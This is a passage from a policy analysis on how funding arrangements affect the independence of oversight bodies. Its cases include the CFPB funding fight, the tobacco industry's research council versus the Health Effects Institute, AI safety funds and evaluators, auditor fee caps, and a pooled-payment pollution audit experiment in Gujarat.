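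The House bill would also have taken most of the reserves, about $338 million. That provision did not become law, but it shows that a reserve is also vulnerable if the same legislature can rewrite its rules.

### The dispute over "combined earnings"

Vought could go without new money only as long as the reserves lasted. They fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September. He then asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, whether the bureau could still draw on the Fed.

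Dodd-Frank requires the Fed to pay the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings." The Fed began operating in late 1914 and made a profit every year until 2022, when higher interest rates raised what it had to pay banks on their deposits. In 2024 it paid out $68 billion more interest than it received. On November 7, 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* that "earnings" means profits. On that reading, the Fed had nothing to transfer, and the director should have reported the shortage to Congress and the president.

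Hal Scott, a retired Harvard law professor, had published this argument five days after the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, and companies that the bureau was suing soon repeated it in court. Under Chopra, the bureau's lawyers replied that "earnings" can simply mean money earned, and that Congress had written "net earnings" in the Federal Reserve Act when it meant something narrower. They also argued that Congress had wanted the bureau to have stable funding. Under Vought, the bureau reversed its position. The director controlled the bureau's legal arguments as well as its funding requests.

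Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who had blocked mass layoffs at the bureau in March 2025, rejected the department's reading on December 30 and required Vought to ask the Fed for money. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) makes a serious argument against her ruling. A House draft of December 2009 would have drawn the money from the Fed's "total system expenses," and Congress replaced those words with "combined earnings," which suggests that it wanted a narrower source. The change is weaker evidence that Congress meant the bureau to lose its income whenever the Fed ran a loss, since in 2010 the Fed had made a profit every year for nearly a century. Under the department's reading, a rise in interest rates could shut down the policing of credit card companies, and it is hard to see why Congress would want that.

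Vought requested $145 million in January 2026 and $75.8 million in March, about two-fifths of what the bureau had drawn in an average quarter of 2024. Judges could make him request money, but the law left the amount largely to him.

### The bureau in late 2026

The courts have mostly sided with the bureau's defenders. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the order against mass layoffs (Berry 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July the bureau and its staff union agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Vought's authority as acting director ended on August 1, and Mark Paoletta took his place.

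On September 25 a federal judge in Oregon ruled for a group of states that had sued over the funding. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026), the judge held that Paoletta must request the money the bureau needs, and that Vought's refusal was unlawful and violated the separation of powers. Two other judges had already ruled similarly, according to Berry (*Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

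These victories kept the bureau open, but they did not keep it working as before. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on December 1 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that almost 40 percent of the staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures that the order against layoffs could not prevent. The bureau closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Its leaders say they are reducing the burden on companies and respecting the limits of the law.

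The next director may have more freedom to cut staff. In September, the Senate banking committee sent Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, to the full Senate on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). His confirmation would end the agreed freeze on layoffs, although the lawsuit over the plan to cut two-thirds of the workforce continues.

### The democratic objection

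Congress oversees the bureau even though it does not vote on its funding each year. The Senate confirms permanent directors, who testify to Congress twice a year, and GAO audits the bureau's accounts. Congress can also change the funding formula, as it did in 2025. Many opponents of the bureau's funding think Congress should never have given up its yearly vote. Justice Samuel Alito went too far in his dissent from the 2024 ruling, quoted in the ABA Journal, when he wrote that the bureau "may bankroll its own agenda without any congressional control or oversight."

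Alito would have had a stronger argument if he had objected to what happens when Congress does nothing. An agency on yearly appropriations gets no money until both chambers agree to fund it, so either chamber can demand changes in return. The bureau can keep drawing money until both chambers and the president agree to stop it, or two-thirds of each chamber override his veto. A House majority that thinks the bureau has gone too far can do very little alone. The bureau's rules also involve political choices, such as how much access to credit to give up to protect borrowers, and voters have a fair claim to influence those choices.

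Justice Elena Kagan used history to answer the dissent, writing that the bureau's funding would have "fit right in" during the late eighteenth century, as Good Morning America reported. That is a good reply to the claim that the funding is unconstitutional, but the age of a practice doesn't show that it is democratic.

The events of 2025 complicate the objection, because they showed that the bureau was still under political control. The formula had reduced Congress's influence but not the president's. Vought's defenders can say that voters elected Trump and that the bureau should follow his policies. But Congress had just voted to let the bureau draw up to $446 million a year, and Vought, whom the Senate had never confirmed to run the bureau, tried to draw nothing. If Congress had appropriated the money itself, a 1974 law would have restricted the president's power to withhold it. That might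 not have been enough, since the Trump administration has withheld appropriated money from other programs and disputes the law's limits. Still, by giving up its power to punish the bureau through the budget, Congress also lost a way to protect it.

Both parties now want to control what the other's directors can do. In June 2026 all 11 Democrats on the Senate banking committee backed a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in (Berry 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). A few weeks before he left, Vought urged a House panel to put tighter limits on the bureau's money and powers (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). Limits passed then would have applied mostly to his successors, which fits Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves.

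### Who operates the rule

The people who wrote the formula expected pressure from Congress and from the companies that lobby it, and they protected the money against both. They relied on for-cause protection to keep the president from taking over the director's job. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020. The formula stayed the same but became much weaker, because the president could now fire the director who operates it.

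The same thing could happen to a research institute. Suppose a donor signs an enforceable contract to give it $5 million a year for ten years, paid each January when the institute's director asks for it. If the donor gains enough influence over the board to choose the next director, the new director can ask for only $1 million and call the rest unnecessary. The institute would lose $4 million that year without the donor breaking the contract.

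Paying by default would remove part of this weakness. If the donor had to send the full $5 million every January unless an outside trustee agreed to a reduction, a compliant director could not quietly let the money lapse. The director could still spend it badly, as the bureau's closed examinations show. The institute therefore also needs protection for the director's post, including a rule on who fills it after a resignation like the one that let Mulvaney take over the bureau in 2017.

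It also needs someone who can go to court. The staff union and the states kept the bureau from being shut down because federal law allowed them to sue. An institute's employees usually have no right to enforce a donor's promise or the institute's own bylaws unless a contract gives them one. The grant agreement could give that right to a staff representative or to another charity, ideally one that takes no money from the same donor.

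## Research institutes paid by industry: tobacco and air pollution

In 1954 American cigarette makers set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research to fund research on smoking and health. In 1980 vehicle makers and the US government set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to study the health effects of exhaust fumes. Both took money from the industry whose products they studied, recruited respected scientists and promised not to interfere with their work. The council became evidence in a fraud case against the tobacco companies. HEI still operates, and its best-known report upheld findings that industry groups had attacked.

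### What the tobacco lawyers could do

In late 1953, after researchers produced tumors in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Their advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers, promised a research director of "unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry."

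The companies kept that limited promise. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. Outside scientists on the advisory board reviewed applications, and grant recipients could publish their findings. Over four decades the council spent roughly $300 million, but most of its ordinary grants went to basic biology, and few addressed whether cigarettes kill people.

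Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed 77 grantees of the Council for Tobacco Research for *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991). The vast majority said that smoking is addictive and causes serious, often fatal diseases. Tobacco companies were still disputing this in public and citing the research they funded as evidence that the question was open. They could use honest scientists' work this way by paying them to study other questions.

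From the mid-1960s the companies' lawyers also ran a separate program of "special projects", which they picked without the advisory board's approval, often to find expert witnesses for lawsuits and congressional hearings. They paid for some projects directly, hoping that attorney-client privilege would keep the work secret. "We did not want it out in the open," one industry lawyer explained, according to notes of a 1981 meeting.

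Judge H. Lee Sarokin quoted those notes in a 1992 ruling in *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a smoker's lawsuit. An appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. It also took Sarokin off the case because he no longer looked impartial after writing that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation." In 1994 someone leaked thousands of pages of documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and in 1998 a settlement with 46 states forced the companies to close the council and open their files. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, partly through the council.

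The advisory board seems to have been free to choose its own grants. This did little good, because the lawyers could spend the companies' money without asking the board, and outsiders learned how the lawyers worked only when lawsuits and leaks exposed the files. In 2006, a court treated the companies' 1954 promise as evidence against them.

### How far sponsors shift findings

For *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles on whether other people's smoke is harmful. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it is not, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for the articles' quality and other differences, the odds of such a conclusion were 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. The estimate is imprecise, with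 a plausible range from about 16 to 477, but even 16 is a large difference. The companies may have hired people who already doubted the danger rather than changed researchers' minds.

Tobacco is an extreme case. Andreas Lundh and colleagues looked at medicine more broadly in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They compared drug and medical device trials sponsored by manufacturers with trials that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other trials showed that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' trials would.

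Companies have good reason to test the drugs most likely to work, which may explain some of this gap. It doesn't explain why company trials' conclusions agreed with their results less often than other trials' did (a ratio of 0.83). The company trials did about as well as the others on most of the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. A sponsor can still bias a sound trial, for example by comparing its drug with too small a dose of a rival's, or by not publishing disappointing results. An institute that wants to resist its sponsors therefore needs control over the questions, design and publication of its studies as well as good methods.

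### Two payers who distrusted each other

HEI's founders tried to secure that control. In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test whether their emissions harmed health. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms. Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, described what followed as "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to pay jointly for an institute that neither side would run. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired.

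| | Council for Tobacco Research | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Cigarette companies | The EPA and vehicle makers, in roughly equal parts for the core program |
| Who picks the leaders | The companies | Both sides must approve board members, who may not have ties to either |
| Who picks the studies | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects | A Research Committee that the board appoints without asking the sponsors |
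| Who checks the results | Journals, if the researcher publishes | A separate Review Committee that had no part in choosing the study |
| Who publishes | The researcher, though lawyers could keep some projects secret | HEI, which releases every result with the Review Committee's commentary |

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has one committee choose and supervise studies and another review the results, because people who have worked on a study for years may want it to succeed. Its researchers can publish in journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, so they cannot leave out the disappointing ones.

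The sponsors still help shape the five-year plan that sets research priorities, though the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) leaves the final choice to the committees. The sponsors also use the plan to decide whether to renew their funding, so HEI has a reason every five years to propose topics they like. HEI refuses to take positions on policy. Greenbaum said the board feared people would read later findings as a defense of positions HEI had already taken.

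### The 2000 reanalysis

HEI faced its main test over two studies of fine particles, which are soot and other specks small enough to be inhaled deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities study (1993) followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26 percent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data (1995) found a 17 percent difference between the dirtiest and cleanest areas. The EPA relied on both in 1997 when it set its first limits on fine particles.

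Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their participants confidentiality and would not release the data publicly, but they agreed to let HEI arrange an outside check. HEI chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa that had taken no part in either study. The team compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then recalculated the main results. It got 28 percent for the Six Cities study and 18 percent for the Cancer Society study, almost the same as the original results.

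Krewski's team then tested whether the association would disappear under other statistical models or after accounting for other possible causes, such as climate, income and access to health care. It remained, but the team also found that sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, was associated with higher death rates in the Cancer Society data, and that the risk from particles was greater for people with less schooling. HEI published all of these findings in 2000.

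The result of the reanalysis was unwelcome to industry, which paid about half of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) core budget, but the vehicle makers kept funding it. HEI's *Annual Report 2025* still lists 19 of them as sponsors. The EPA, which paid the other half, had wanted the studies confirmed. Either outcome would have pleased one funder and disappointed the other, as HEI's founders intended. The reanalysis is therefore little evidence of how HEI would cope if both funders wanted the same answer.

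In November 2025 the EPA asked a federal court to strike down the stricter limit on fine particles that it had adopted in 2024 and that industry groups were fighting. EPA grants for HEI's air pollution program fell from $4.30 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.22 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.25 million. Some of the industry money probably comes from oil companies for energy research, so the exact split for air pollution is unclear, but the EPA and industry no longer appear to contribute equally.

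The annual report doesn't explain the fall, but it doesn't look like a punishment, because EPA contracts for HEI's energy research more than doubled to $5.14 million over the same period. In total the EPA paid HEI slightly more than before, and its payments made up about 56 percent of HEI's income. HEI's weakness is its savings, because it has spent more than it earned for two years and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million. Donors have restricted most of what remains to particular uses, and the unrestricted $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 20 percent, and a cut of that size could reduce HEI's funding even if nobody intended it to.

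### Independence clauses with a single payer

In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new nonprofit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its founder, Derek Yach, had helped create the world's tobacco control treaty while at the World Health Organization (WHO). The foundation's bylaws and its agreement with the company included assurances that the company would not control the foundation's research and that the foundation could publish freely.

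The WHO answered within weeks that it "will not partner with the Foundation" and urged governments to do the same. The treaty obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. In a 2019 article in *Tobacco Control*, Yvette van der Eijk, Lisa Bero and Ruth Malone reviewed the foundation's founding documents and argued that these did not support its claim to be independent. The foundation also promoted research on helping smokers switch to less harmful products, which suited its funder, Philip Morris, as the company was investing heavily in a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it.

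The clauses could not make up for the foundation's dependence on one funder with one interest. Under HEI's design, the EPA's money would have kept the institute running if the car makers had withdrawn in anger. The foundation had no such backup, and many of the researchers it needed would not take its grants. Philip Morris cut its yearly payments in 2020. In 2023 the two sides ended the agreement with a last payment of $122.5 million, and the foundation said it would accept no more money from the tobacco or nicotine industry. It changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in 2024. Philip Morris can no longer threaten to stop paying, but the foundation still runs on money from Philip Morris, so researchers who objected to that source have little reason to change their minds.

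### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023. That October it announced the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study the dangers of advanced AI and ways to test for them. The four companies and several philanthropies contributed more than $10 million. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund and distributed the money. The companies had a voice in the fund through its advisory committee, which the launch text, reposted in AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), describes as made up of independent experts, company experts and people with experience in grantmaking.

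Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum has managed the fund directly ever since. This ended the separation, although no one had tried to end it. HEI's committees answer to its own board, so its separation does not depend on a contractor.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits the selection to "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or say whether grantees may publish whatever they find. Unlike at HEI, the funders' own association now selects the researchers, and no second committee reviews the finished work.

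*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated appeal for donations to a rival fund, argues that companies favor research that suits their strengths, citing the AI Safety Fund's focus on testing models for dangerous abilities. The rival fund clearly benefits from this argument, but the history of the Council for Tobacco Research shows that the worry is reasonable. The AI Safety Fund compares well with the tobacco council in one respect, because it funds research on the dangers of its funders' own products, which the council's ordinary grants mostly avoided. This research includes work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and on whether AI could help people cause large-scale harm. The Forum could easily answer much of the criticism by naming its reviewers, barring company staff from the selection and guaranteeing grantees the right to publish.

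### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test the AI products that children use. The institute began with an annual budget of $20 million, according to CNN. Its funders include Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The institute says on its website that "some of our funders make AI products that we test."

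According to Common Sense Media's launch announcement (2026), the institute has sole responsibility for its standards, research and evaluations, and "complete editorial independence" over what it publishes. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from its board of advisors, but someone who left OpenAI last month could join. Unlike HEI, the institute chooses the products, runs the tests and publishes the ratings itself, under a parent organization that can rewrite the rules.

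The parent also campaigns on policy, which HEI does not allow itself to do. In January 2026, four months before the launch, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children's safety with AI. A reader could fairly wonder whether the institute would judge its parent's political ally strictly.

On October 7, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated OpenAI's new mode for teenagers "Unacceptable Risk" and called on the company to stop marketing it. The testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the mode's launch in August. They reported that ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases in which it should have referred a teenager in crisis to outside help. They also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and the parent received no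 alert. The assessment discloses that makers of some of the products it covers help fund the institute.

OpenAI disputed the findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company replied that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI also said that its own, larger dataset showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18. If the company is right about the linking, the result on alerts is weaker than it looks, and a separate review committee like HEI's might have caught the problem before publication.

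Even so, the institute published a damning assessment of a funder's product within months of taking the money, something the tobacco council never did in four decades. Its list of funders still includes the OpenAI Foundation but gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $20 million the institute would lose if the foundation stopped giving.

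## Limits on one payer's share, and payment from a common fund

A funding cap protects an organization by keeping any one funder's share of its income small. A pooled fund collects money from many payers, and someone outside their control distributes it, so no payer can reward or punish a particular recipient. Auditors and charities already work under rules that resemble caps. Pooled payment is rarer, but economists have tested it on pollution auditors in India, and several writers propose it for AI evaluators.

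### What existing limits trigger

Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them. *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) addresses this conflict for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, and Britain kept an amended version after leaving the EU. Under the British version, an audit firm that has received more than 15 percent of its total fees from one such client in each of the past three years must tell the client's audit committee, the part of the board that deals with the auditor, and discuss how to protect the firm's independence. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the firm may continue, for two more years at most.

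A firm can therefore exceed the limit for about five years before it has to give up the client. Members of the client's board make the decision. They have reason to want a reliable audit because shareholders may sue them over a bad one, but they still represent the payer.

The regulation is stricter about the other services that auditors sell to the companies they audit. After an auditor has sold a client such services for three years, its fees for them may not exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over those years. If a bank pays €10 million a year for its audit, the same firm can sell it at most €7 million of other work a year. The regulation also bans some services outright, including bookkeeping, payroll and anything that involves the auditor in the client's management decisions (official text on EUR-Lex).

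American tax law tests how much of a charity's support comes from the public, but does not cap what one donor can give. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity usually must show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Each private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, and a donor and their close family and companies are treated as one donor. Money from governments and other public charities generally counts in full. A charity that fails the test two years in a row normally becomes a private foundation, which means a tax on its investment income, tighter rules on dealings with its donors and smaller tax deductions for many of them.

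Suppose a charity receives $60 million over five years, $36 million of it from one donor. Only $1.2 million of that donor's money counts toward the charity's public share. If the other $24 million comes from thousands of small donors, the public share is $25.2 million, or 42 percent, and the charity passes even though one person supplies 60 percent of its income. If the $24 million comes from ten donors giving $2.4 million each, only half of it counts, the public share is 22 percent, and the charity fails. The test rewards a broad base of support but doesn't measure whether the charity could survive losing its largest donor.

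### Enron and the evidence on fees

Enron, a Texas energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A few weeks later, after Enron complained, the firm took Carl Bass, an in-house expert who had objected to Enron's accounting, off Enron matters. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

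*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the Enron case to argue that financial dependence undermines oversight. It did at Andersen, but the dependence was in the Houston office, where partners had built their careers on the account. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 15 percent test would not have flagged it. The EU's 70 percent ceiling on non-audit fees would have, because those fees were larger than the audit fee. A cap on an evaluator's income from one AI company could similarly miss a team that depends on that company if the organization as a whole has diversified funding.

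Research on whether high fees corrupt audits has produced mixed results. In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson studied American companies soon after they had to disclose what they paid their auditors. Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis with better controls for company performance, and most of the link with accounting adjustments disappeared. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam (2002) found that higher fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. In *Does Size Matter?* (2001), J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis found that audit offices were,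 if anything, stricter with their largest clients.

Koivula and Tlaie overstate what these studies found when they write that research on auditing shows a systematic bias toward management. The most likely reason for the weak results is that a big audit firm that favors one client risks lawsuits and its reputation with thousands of others. A small AI evaluator with three or four clients has much less to deter it.

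Credit ratings provide clearer evidence, because the agencies changed who paid. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012) that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and that its ratings rose to the same level once bond issuers paid instead.

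### What a cap costs

Suppose an institute spends $12 million a year, of which one donor gives $7.2 million and smaller funders give $4.8 million. It also holds $6 million in reserve. If its board caps any one donor's share of annual income at 20 percent and the smaller funders' giving stays the same, the large donor can give only $1.2 million, because cutting the gift also reduces the total.

| | No cap | 20 percent cap |
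|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $7.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Other funders | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Yearly budget | $12 million | $6 million |
| Reserve | $6 million | $6 million |
| How long the reserve could replace the largest donor | 10 months | 5 years |

Under a 20 percent cap, the donor can give at most $1.2 million, a fifth of the resulting $6 million budget. A board that calculated the limit from the present budget would get $2.4 million, but cutting the donor's gift to that amount would shrink the budget to $7.2 million, and the gift would be a third of it. With this cap, the institute can never spend more than 1.25 times what its other funders give.

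To become independent, the institute gives up half of its budget and probably about half of its staff. It could then publish something that infuriates its largest donor and carry on unchanged for five years, instead of having ten months to find $7.2 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the organization can do with $6 million. A policy institute would produce fewer papers, but an evaluator might be unable to pay for the specialists and computing that a serious test requires.

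The board could avoid the loss by raising more money elsewhere, but to spend $12 million under the cap, the institute would need $9.6 million from other funders, twice what they give now. An easier option is to let the donor exceed the cap only with gifts to the reserve. One extra gift of $6 million would double the reserve, which could then replace the donor's funding for 20 months without the institute first cutting its budget. The institute would still depend on the donor, but it would have time to look for other funders.

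A cap also makes the institute more sensitive to its other funders, because if one of them withdraws $800,000, the large donor must then give $200,000 less. The cap also works only if the payers are separate. Five donors who each give 20 percent satisfy the rule, but if all five hold shares in the same AI company, one unfavorable report on that company could upset them all at once. A sensible cap would count funders with a large stake in the same company as one funder, much as American tax law counts a family as one donor.

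If no client may supply more than 15 percent of an evaluator's income, the evaluator needs at least seven clients, or ten if the cap is 10 percent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* puts the number of frontier AI companies at roughly five. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that an evaluator could stay below a limit more easily by serving other companies or by selling services other than audits. Serving other companies is safer, since selling extra services to the companies it audits would put the evaluator in a position closer to Andersen's.

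### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must have an auditor measure their emissions every year and report them to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses the auditor and pays the bill. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some never took them.

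Working with the regulator, the economists changed the system for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The new arrangement ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
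- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeated ones earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

For comparison, the researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The worst results were for airborne particles. Auditors reported 7 percent of factories over the limit, while the independent engineers found 59 percent over it. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

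The reform made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from the reform attracting better auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest factories improved most because the regulator cut off utilities or threatened closure in more than 70 percent of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but rarely for small breaches. Part of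 the result comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of such readings. They had good reason to believe the readings were genuine, because the same factories had records of violations.

This experiment can't show that a pooled fund works alone, though people who favor pooled funds often cite it. Every factory in the new system got all four changes, and the sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from a pool would have a reason to be lenient to get chosen again. Without repeated measurements, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or take a bribe.

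Pay for accuracy may have mattered, since reported pollution jumped when it began at the start of the second year, although something else could have changed at the same time. Checking auditors' work may have mattered too. Auditors who had recently been checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, presumably because they thought somebody might check them there.

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether factories would have paid into one. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the independent engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

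### The levy that pays for audit oversight

After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms. Under section 109, the board covers most of its costs with a compulsory levy on companies listed on American stock markets and, since 2010, on stockbrokers. A company's share depends on its market value. Companies rarely refuse to pay, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind on the levy. The audit firms pay the board only small fees, so the firms it punishes cannot cut off most of its funding.

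But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, appoints the board's members and must approve its budget and the size of the levy each year. The law originally let the SEC remove members only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and did the same for the head of the consumer finance bureau in 2020.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that neither this plan nor the proposal to cut the consumer bureau's ceiling to zero could stay in the budget bill. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new leadership. That October the remaining members proposed to cut their own salaries by 20 percent. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that the budget the SEC approved in January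 cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent.

The PCAOB's total budget for 2026 fell by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million. The levy fell by more, from $375.9 million to $306 million, and the board expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff during the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, who called budget oversight "a crucial check" on the board's power over audit firms and compared the levy to a tax on public companies. He has a point, since the board can end an accountant's career and its members are unelected. But the same check lets an SEC that wants less enforcement reduce it by cutting the board's budget.

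The White House also has some control over the board's money. Its budget office applies a 2011 law's automatic spending cuts to the board, even though companies fund it, not taxpayers. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) put the amount withheld for 2026 at $20.6 million, which the board normally gets back the following year.

The pressure has continued under a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. In August 2026 the board planned to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it adopted a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC agrees, the budget will have fallen by about an eighth in two years. These cuts are modest compared with what happened at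 the consumer bureau. The levy did keep companies from withholding money, but it left the board exposed to the government body that sets the amount.

### Pooled pay for AI evaluators

AI evaluators currently get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they test. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies instead pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, so five companies would raise $50 million to $250 million a year. Evaluators who work with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

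Tying contributions to capital spending makes the fund grow with the industry, but some AI companies rent their computing from others and may have little capital spending. Total spending on computing would be a fairer base. Such unequal contributions also bring back the problem that caps address. If one company supplied half of a voluntary fund, its departure would halve every evaluator's budget.

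A voluntary fund has a worse problem, which is free riding. Suppose five companies each pay $20 million into a fund that tests all their models. If one stops paying, it saves $20 million, and the fund still has $80 million to test everyone. That company keeps nearly all the benefit of public trust in the industry, and the other four have the same incentive to stop paying. The fund could respond by testing only the companies that pay, but then a company could avoid an embarrassing report by leaving, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

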